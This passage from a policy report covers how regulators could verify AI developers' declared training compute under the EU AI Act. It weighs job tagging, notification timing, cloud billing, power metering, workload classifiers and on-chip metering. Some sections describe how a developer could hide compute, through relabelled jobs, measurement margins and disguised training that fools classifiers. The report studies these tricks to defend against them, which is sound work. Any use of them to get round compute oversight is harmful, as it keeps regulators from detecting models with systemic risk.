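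When a model has several parents, the sum should include each shared ancestor only once. Suppose two parents descend from the same pre-training run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and each was then trained for another 10^24 FLOP. The total for a model merged from them is 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting the pre-training run twice would give 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

### How much mislabelling matters

Suppose a run truly used C operations, the threshold is T, and a share m of the run carries another model's name. The recorded total is (1 − m) × C, which falls below the threshold only if:

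m > 1 − T/C

A small labelling error matters only for models near the threshold. If a run used 1.2 times the threshold, its declared total falls below the threshold when more than about 17 per cent of its compute is missing from the records. For a run at five times the threshold, more than 80 per cent would have to be missing.

Measurement error makes this easier. The European Commission lets providers use any method that they judge accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. If the truth is 30 per cent above the report, the report contains only 1/1.3, or 77 per cent, of the true total. The condition then becomes:

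m > 1 − 1.3 × T/C

| True size of the run | Share that must be missing, exact measurement | Share that must be missing, estimate at the low end of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 × threshold | 4% | None |
| 1.2 × threshold | 17% | None |
| 1.5 × threshold | 33% | 13% |
| 2 × threshold | 50% | 35% |
| 5 × threshold | 80% | 74% |
| 10 × threshold | 90% | 87% |

So a run that used up to 1.3 times the threshold can be declared below it even if every tag is correct. The Commission requires the figure to reflect the provider's best judgement, which rules out picking the low end on purpose. The provider must also document its assumptions and uncertainties. But an outsider would find it hard to tell whether a low figure was really the provider's best judgement.

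For a larger run, the margin reduces the number of jobs a dishonest developer has to relabel. If the thirty-day example run lasted sixty days, it would use 2.07 × 10^25 FLOP. To get below the threshold, the developer would have to relabel 32 of the 60 jobs if compute were measured exactly, but only 23 if it were estimated at the low end of the margin.

Random mistakes are much less dangerous. A run of 35 one-day jobs that totals about 1.2 times the threshold would fall below it if seven jobs were missing. If each tag independently had a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, seven or more errors would occur in about one run in 190,000. But restarted jobs usually inherit their tags, so one wrong name copied through the last seven jobs would have the same effect. Checking the tag whenever a run changes its name or settings would therefore catch more errors than checking a random sample of jobs.

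### What counts as training

Experts disagree about which work to include in the total, so even correct tags and exact measurements do not settle it. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the European Act was drafted. Developers now use much more compute for other methods, so the disagreement affects more of the total.

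The table applies three sets of rules to an imaginary model. Amounts are in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Work | Amount | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Tag entry needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | 7.8 | Counts | Counts | Counts | Run and parent checkpoint |
| Generating attempts for reinforcement learning | 1.2 | Counts | Counts | No specific rule | Role of the job |
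| Generating private training data | 1.5 | Counts | Excluded | No specific rule | Role, and the model that uses the data |
| Training a separate teacher model | 3.0 | Excluded | Excluded | No specific rule | The teacher's own lineage |
| Discarded branch | 2.0 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Outcome |
| Evaluations | 0.2 | Excluded | Excluded | No specific rule | Purpose |
| **Total counted** | | **10.5** | **9.0** | **At least 7.8** | |

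Based on the same job records, the model is above the European threshold under the Commission's rules and below it under Erben and colleagues' rules.

The two totals differ because of synthetic data, which is training data that another model generates. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and the Act's recital 111 names synthetic data generation as an example. The Commission includes rejected samples, so a developer that generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed them to find those ten.

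Erben and colleagues instead count work that directly updates the final model's weights, or whose output depends on the model's current state. They exclude generated text that a developer could reuse for any model, because it resembles text written by people, whose production nobody counts in FLOP. They also argue that the rules should treat a company that makes its own data the same as one that buys it. The compute needed for each sample also varies with how many others the developer rejects, so there is no standard figure. They acknowledge that recital 111 supports counting the compute used to generate data.

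The Commission's approach fits the purpose of the threshold better, since the generated data can improve the model as much as further training would. But providers need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible data, because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. In the example, publishing the data would lower the total from 10.5 to 9.0 without changing the model. The tag would need to record whether and when the data was published.

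Both sets of rules count the compute used to generate data that depends on the model's current state, which can be a very large amount. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on it took about 10^11. A record of the training jobs alone would have missed more than 99 per cent of the compute.

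In distillation, the existing model is called the teacher. Neither the Commission nor Erben and colleagues count the compute used to train the teacher, though Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to produce its labels for the new model.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, object that this lets a developer build a capable model without crossing a threshold. They estimate that reusing an existing model can reduce the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten, and suggest that regulators account for the saving. A model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP might then count as 2 × 10^25. A tag could identify the teacher, but the adjustment would require an estimate of how much compute training would have taken without the teacher, which job records can't provide.

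**Discarded branches.** Developers often train versions of a model that they later abandon, and all three sets of rules exclude the compute used for them. The Forum excludes it because the final model does not explicitly include anything from those branches. Erben and colleagues compare what a developer learns from them to insights from earlier research, and the Commission excludes compute that helps only through lessons people learn.

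When a job starts, nobody knows whether its results will be kept, so someone has to enter the outcome later, when the developer may already know that the total is too high. The chain of parent checkpoints limits misreporting, because it shows which jobs led to the released model.

**Safety work.** Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training from the compute total. Safety techniques are often difficult to separate from capability techniques, and can improve both safety and capability. An exemption would also give developers an incentive to enter "safety" in the purpose field for other work. Counting safety training could discourage it, however. A developer at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP that spent another 2 × 10^23 on teaching its model to refuse dangerous requests would cross the European threshold because of that work.

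The Commission's distinction is easier to apply. It includes any training that changes the weights, whatever its purpose, and excludes evaluations and red-teaming (in which testers try to make a model misbehave) if they only diagnose problems.

Suppose a developer trains ten models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each and uses their weights to start one larger model. The Commission would count the compute of all ten, or 9 × 10^25 FLOP before any further training. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest single total, here 9 × 10^24, because combining models may not increase capabilities proportionally. They admit this could let a developer hide compute by joining one large model with several slightly smaller ones. The Forum would count all ten if the developer then trained the combination further as one model. A tag that lists all ten parents would support any of these rules.

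The Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent. Erben and colleagues would let developers leave out techniques that together use less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. They reason that this is about the size of the measurement error, and that thresholds are meant to separate models that differ by a factor of ten. But the developer of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could leave out 19 per cent and report 9.7 × 10^24, which is below a 10^25 threshold. Job tags make the allowance less necessary, because the records would already contain the small jobs.

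### When the developer has to notify

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will meet it. The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run, because providers plan and reserve machines in advance. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must still monitor actual and expected compute use throughout the model's life.

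Erben and colleagues identify six points at which a developer learns more about the final total:

| Point | Usual timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Most compute that will be available |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Rough size of the model and amount of data |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested design and settings |
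| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final plan and reserved machines |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use |
| End of training | Typically 2–6 months later | Final total |

The study recommends notification at the fourth point, when the developer has a reliable estimate but has not yet used most of the compute. The timing is approximate, and the study's summary puts this first notice three to four weeks before training, earlier than the table does. The developer would then submit a fuller report after training and another when the model is final.

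The first notice would include the number and type of accelerators for each stage, the expected utilisation and number format, and the method behind the estimate. Developers would also give the shortest and longest expected duration and a timetable. After training, they should keep records of the measured utilisation, the actual duration and the model's architecture for the regulator.

The Commission asks for less in a notification about the threshold. The provider must give its estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how it got the estimate, including any approximations. That is precise enough given the allowed error, but rounding can hide whether a model is above the threshold. The example run's 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP would appear as 1.0 × 10^25.

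### Early notice from the first job

When an engineer submits the first job, the scheduler could add the expected compute in the job's tag to the parent's total and alert the developer's legal staff, or the regulator, if the sum is near a threshold. The alert should start at 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, because the Commission's 30 per cent margin means the true total could then reach 10^25.

For the thirty-day example run, the alert would come on the first day. If the developer then took the full two weeks to notify, it would still have used less than half of the run's compute. If it waited until the recorded total passed 10^25 on the 29th day, the two weeks would end after training had finished.

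The scheduler could also correct a low estimate. Suppose the developer had declared 8 × 10^24 FLOP for the thirty days. After ten days, the jobs would have used about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP instead of the planned 2.7 × 10^24. At that rate the run would use 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP in total, so the scheduler could warn the developer almost three weeks before the run ended.

This would still be later than Erben and colleagues recommend, because the first job starts at their fifth point. The law could bring earlier notice by requiring developers to register a run when they reserve the machines, and having the scheduler accept only jobs from registered runs. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) suggests that companies share the expected start and end dates and the expected compute before a frontier run. The tag would need only two new fields, for the dates.

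An automatic alert cannot stop a developer from giving a deliberately low estimate, but it creates a dated record of what the developer expected. That record would also be useful in California, where the law depends partly on the developer's intent.

### Models that another company modifies

The European Commission treats all later training by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. Another company that modifies the model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. The Commission reasons that this much training probably changes the model significantly.

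If another company had trained Apertus 1.5 from the first version's weights, the threshold would have been a third of the first version's 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Continued pre-training used 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, well below that. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute instead uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

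The rule keeps small companies from taking on a developer's duties because of minor fine-tuning, but it can leave a gap near the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.9 × 10^24. The lineage total of 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds the threshold, but under these criteria alone neither company would have to notify the Commission, because the first stayed below the threshold and the second used less than a third of the original compute. The one-third rule is only indicative, and the Commission could still designate the model as having systemic risk because of its capabilities.

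A cumulative total stored with each checkpoint would reveal such cases, but only if the first company publishes it or passes it on with the weights. The count for the next developer's first job could then start from that total instead of zero.

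## How outsiders can check a developer's declared total

A developer can mislead a regulator about training compute by understating a declared run, as when the example run of 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP appears in the records as 9.7 × 10^24, or by training a large model without declaring it. Erben and colleagues treat these failures separately because a check on a declared figure cannot be applied to an undeclared run.

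| Check | Failure it can expose | Data it needs | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing estimates | Understated run | Developer's own figures | One party supplies them all |
| Cloud records | Mostly understated runs | Provider's billing and usage data | Gives only an upper limit |
| Energy use | Understated run | A trusted meter | Energy per operation varies |
| Workload classification | Both | Chip readings or power measurements | Disguised work |
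| On-chip metering | Both | New, tamper-resistant chips | No working system yet |
| Model performance | Both | Access to the model | Better algorithms |
| Customer identification | Undeclared run | Provider's customer files | False identities |
| Register of clusters | Undeclared run | Company reports, chip sales, satellite images | Small or hidden clusters |
| Whistleblowers | Both | Staff who know and speak | Silence proves nothing |

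### Comparing estimates

The easiest check uses figures the developer can already calculate. Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator compare the hardware-based and parameter-based estimates, and treat an implausible gap, such as more than tenfold, as evidence of non-compliance. The regulator could make a third estimate by calculating chip-hours from the energy used in training.

The limit has to be loose because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A tenfold limit would catch a misplaced exponent, or a developer that changed one figure but not the other. It would miss a developer that lowered both figures by the same proportion, because the ratio between them would not change. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot detect fraudulent reporting. The regulator, or someone it trusts, would need access to the hardware to verify the figures directly.

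### Cloud providers' records

When a developer rents its accelerators, the provider keeps its own record of the hours. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on providers' privacy policies and interviews with six companies to describe what data providers collect. Billing data show what hardware a customer had and for how long, and Heim and colleagues consider these data very difficult or impossible for the customer to alter. Providers also monitor power use and network traffic to keep their clusters working, and some record how busy each accelerator is. They do not normally see customers' code, training data or model settings.

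A provider can use billing data to estimate a customer's compute budget, which is the most the customer could have computed at an assumed utilisation. A customer that rents the example cluster for sixty days has a budget of 2.07 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. It might have used all of this to train one model above the European threshold, split it among three models below the threshold, or used it to answer users' questions. Measurements of chip activity make the total more accurate, but the total is still only an upper limit for any one run, much like the cap in IBM's reporting tool.

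An upper limit on a developer's total computation is most useful for clearing the developer of suspicion. If the developer owns no machines and could not have performed 10^25 operations on everything it rented, the regulator needs no further evidence. If the limit is higher, the regulator has to ask how the developer divided the computation among jobs, and the answer depends on the tags.

When a developer spreads a run over several providers, each provider records only part of the total. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of use as well as the total. Providers could then spot a customer computing fast enough for a frontier run, even if it left before its total reached the threshold.

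About 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues say the European Union would therefore have to enforce its law abroad or cooperate with other governments. They also suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their providers for the records and submit them as proof. The records are weaker evidence when the provider and the developer belong to the same company, as is the case for some of the largest developers.

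### Energy use

A developer could hide some computing even from an electricity meter outside its control, because the energy each operation uses isn't fixed. It depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the developer controls. The developer could do its declared work efficiently, use the energy it saved for hidden work, and still have a normal electricity total. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how tightly an electricity total limits hidden computing.

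The paper expresses the hidden work as a share of everything the machine could have computed in the period:

hidden share = h × (r₁ − r₀) ÷ c + overhead

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, r₁ and r₀ are the highest and lowest plausible energy use per declared operation, and c is the lowest energy use of a hidden operation. The last term covers uncertainty about other power use, such as cooling. Suppose the declared work uses 40 per cent of capacity and between 1 and 1.5 units of energy per operation, while a hidden operation uses 0.8 units. Leaving out the last term, the hidden share is 0.4 × 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 25 per cent. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

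The researchers used measurements from Nvidia A100 GPUs to put the worst-case share of hidden work at 116 per cent. The share can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a number format that the chip processes faster. The worst case may be unachievable in practice, but they found a schedule that hid at least 41 per cent while matching the energy use of honest work. When the operator faced the most restrictions and the verifier could rerun the declared work under the observed conditions, the limit fell to 5.9 per cent.

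Even 5.9 per cent matters for a run close to a threshold. The example cluster could perform at most 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in thirty days, so the hidden work could amount to 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about 15 per cent of the example run. The calculation also assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work took place. Energy data could expose a large omission at a closely controlled site, but they could not distinguish a run of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP from one of 1.04 × 10^25.

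### Recognising training from chip readings

Workload classification uses measurements to determine what kind of work a chip is doing. It could reveal, for example, that chips declared as serving customers were training a model.

Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures, but the figure comes from a test of telling training jobs apart from one another. In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) used GPU readings from 3,430 jobs on a supercomputer at MIT to identify which of 26 neural networks each job was training. All of these were AI training jobs, according to *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the collection. The accuracy therefore does not measure how well the software would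 separate training from other work.

Heim and colleagues, whom Ansari cites for the figure, are more cautious about it. They point out that researchers in this field mostly ran the test jobs themselves, on only a few hardware configurations. They add that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if a provider had to report each suspected case to a regulator.

Ansari also wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate disguise. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran such a test two months later in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They took nine standard readings, including power, temperature and memory use, at one-second intervals during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the other work, so a provider that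 checked 10,000 non-training jobs would have about 300 false alarms to investigate.

Over five rounds, the researchers devised new disguises and then improved the classifier. It detected 43 to 87 per cent of the hardest cases, in which the disguise was new to the classifier and exploited knowledge of how an earlier version worked. It detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training that ran on several GPUs. That is encouraging for detecting frontier training, although the largest machines in the test had only eight GPUs.

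These results hold only if the readings are genuine. A cloud provider can usually trust them because it controls the machines its customers use. A regulator can't trust them when the developer owns the machines, because the developer's software collects the readings and could replace them with false ones.

### Measuring power from outside

The regulator could instead use its own sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, and separated training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. Training was easiest to recognise when the GPU updated the model's weights, which does not happen when a finished model answers questions.

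An improved detector caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the four disguises tested, and 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. Adding a rule that looked for the weight update raised detection under the fourth to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so they would be expensive to use for long.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes software that learned what declared work looks like in recordings of a GPU's supply current and flagged anything else. It therefore did not need examples of every way to disguise undeclared work. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second recordings that contained hidden training, and raised one false alarm over 8.8 hours of declared work.

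The method depends on a good reference recording. If the recording leaves out some of the declared work, the monitor raises alarms almost constantly, which at least shows that something is wrong. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is making the recording, the monitor may later classify training as normal.

Both studies used one GPU, and it is unclear how well the methods would work on a large cluster. One false alarm in 8.8 hours is weak evidence of the true rate, but at that rate, 10,000 monitored accelerators would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. A verifier would probably have to monitor a sample of accelerators, or respond only when many raised an alarm together.

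A single meter on a data centre's power supply would be much easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect large training runs from the rhythm of a building's power use, which rises and falls as the accelerators all compute and then exchange results, about once a second. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but the method caught at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way over a day.

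In small training experiments, this disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result. A developer trying to stay below a compute threshold would therefore have to hide even more compute. However, the study had no measurements from a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could also trigger the alarm.

Even a perfect classifier would not show which model a job was training, so it could not expose a tag with the wrong model's name.

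### Metering and proof on the chip

A chip that counted its own operations and signed the total could provide a record the developer could not easily change. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations and data transfers, but Ansari considers them weak protection because they were designed for debugging and firmware can access them. Some proposals would add thousands of small security circuits to each chip, and ten thousand would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Other proposals would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor the data entering and leaving the chip.

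In April 2026 Ansari rated on-chip metering as "requires R&D", the second-lowest of four grades, and cited an assessment that found no working prototypes. Another estimate in the paper is that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years before enough chips have the feature. Experts disagreed even more about hardware checks between rival states, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. The most optimistic expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

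Even with a trustworthy count, a regulator would still need tags to see which operations belonged to which model.

Under another proposal, the developer would regularly save the model's weights during training and record the data it used. A verifier could then repeat a few sections of the training and see whether they led from one saved checkpoint to the next. If the developer had left two jobs out of the record, the remaining jobs would not explain how the weights changed across the gap. This check could also expose a false model name, which metering and workload classification could not.

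The verifier would need access to the weights and the data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. One suggested solution is to repeat the training on a cluster that both sides trust. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also discusses confidential computing, in which protected hardware lets a developer prove certain facts about a job without revealing its code or data. According to Ansari, both approaches need research before they are ready for this purpose.

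### Finding undeclared runs

A regulator looking for an undeclared run first needs to know who has enough computing power for one. Cloud providers could identify every customer above a certain size, much as banks do under money-laundering rules. Few customers rent on that scale, so providers could investigate each one and find out who ultimately owns it. Heim and colleagues warn that simpler checks may fail because customers can falsify much of the information they give when opening an account.

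The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a stricter system in which developers would notify a government or international body before training a highly capable model. Cloud providers would confirm the notification before giving the developer access to a large cluster. This would make it hard to start an undeclared run on rented machines unless the provider cooperated or the developer split the work.

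A regulator could keep a register of the large clusters that developers own. Erben and colleagues suggest using company announcements, mandatory reports and records of large chip sales. Meta, for example, announced the purchase of 350,000 H100 GPUs. Satellite images and energy data could help locate undeclared clusters, but the researchers consider such monitoring intrusive and probably a last resort.

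If the register's minimum size were too high, it would omit clusters that can reach the European threshold. The revoked American order's limit of 10^20 operations per second would have exempted the example cluster, which has a peak of 10^19 but can reach that threshold in about a month.

A regulator could also use a model's test results to estimate roughly how much compute its training needed, because language models improve fairly predictably as developers use more compute. Erben and colleagues suggest spot checks of models whose declared compute is well below the threshold. The regulator would need only access to the model, so it could use this check even if the developer refused to cooperate.

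Progress in algorithms is the main source of error when estimating training compute from a model's performance. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months, a new model that performs as well as an 18-month-old one may have needed only a quarter of the compute. An estimate based on the older model would then be four times too high. Distillation could cause a similar error. Performance better than the declared compute would suggest is therefore a good reason to ask the developer for its records, but weak grounds for a penalty.

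Staff at a developer or cloud provider could report either failure. The AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which protects people who report breaches of EU law. Erben and colleagues also propose secure channels for anonymous reports. A regulator would still want records to confirm a report, because a disgruntled employee could be mistaken or dishonest.

### Outside records and honesty

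Experience with taxes suggests that people report more honestly when someone else also reports the figure. The US tax authority, the IRS, compares how much income people misreport under different arrangements:

| Type of income | Share misreported |
|---|---|
| Others report it and withhold tax | 1% |
| Others report it but do not withhold tax | 6% |
| Little or no outside reporting | 55% |

Wages are in the first group, because employers report them and withhold tax. Income from a small business is typically in the third. The comparison probably overstates the effect of outside reporting, since business owners also have more complicated accounts and more chances to make honest mistakes. Still, the gap between 6 and 55 per cent is large enough that outside reporting probably explains much of it.

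A developer that rents its machines is a little like an employee, because another company has a record of the transaction, while one that owns its cluster is more like a small business that reports its own income. But an employer's report gives the tax authority almost exactly the figure it needs, whereas a cloud invoice gives only an upper limit on the compute used for a particular model. Compute thresholds also have no equivalent of tax withholding.

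Outside checks can fail if the company being checked controls the checker. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants that tested an alternative. About half the plants kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

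Under the existing system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit, although actual pollution was usually higher. They reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show how much difference each change made.

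Some of these changes would be harder to make for training compute. An engineer can return to a chimney and measure it again, but a training run ends, so the second measurement would have to take place during the run or use records outside the developer's control. There are also few frontier developers and probably few auditors who understand their systems, so random assignment would be difficult if many of those auditors also worked for a developer or its rivals. A central fund and a fixed fee would be easier to copy.

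### Current disclosures and powers

Developers publish little that an outsider could use for these checks. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers score companies on how much they disclose, found that training compute was among the subjects companies were least open about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

The European Union has the clearest power to ask developers for more information. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document the computing resources and time used for training, and the known or estimated energy consumption. On request, they must give this information to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission can also request further documents, and has been able to enforce these obligations since August 2026.

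These duties also apply below the threshold for systemic risk. A developer that estimates its model's training compute at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to notify the Commission, but it must still document the figure and provide it on request. Although the Act does not specifically require job records, the AI Office could probably argue that it needs these records to check a suspicious total, because the Act asks for "other relevant details related to the training".

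An American rule on remote access to advanced chips has been in force since 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. To comply, data centres may need to learn more about their customers, which could help identify who has access to large clusters. But a licence would not show how much compute went into a particular model.

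The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026, could eventually provide a more direct check. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, which may determine whether auditors examine compute records. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditors will have the same conflict of interest that the Gujarat auditors had before the experiment.
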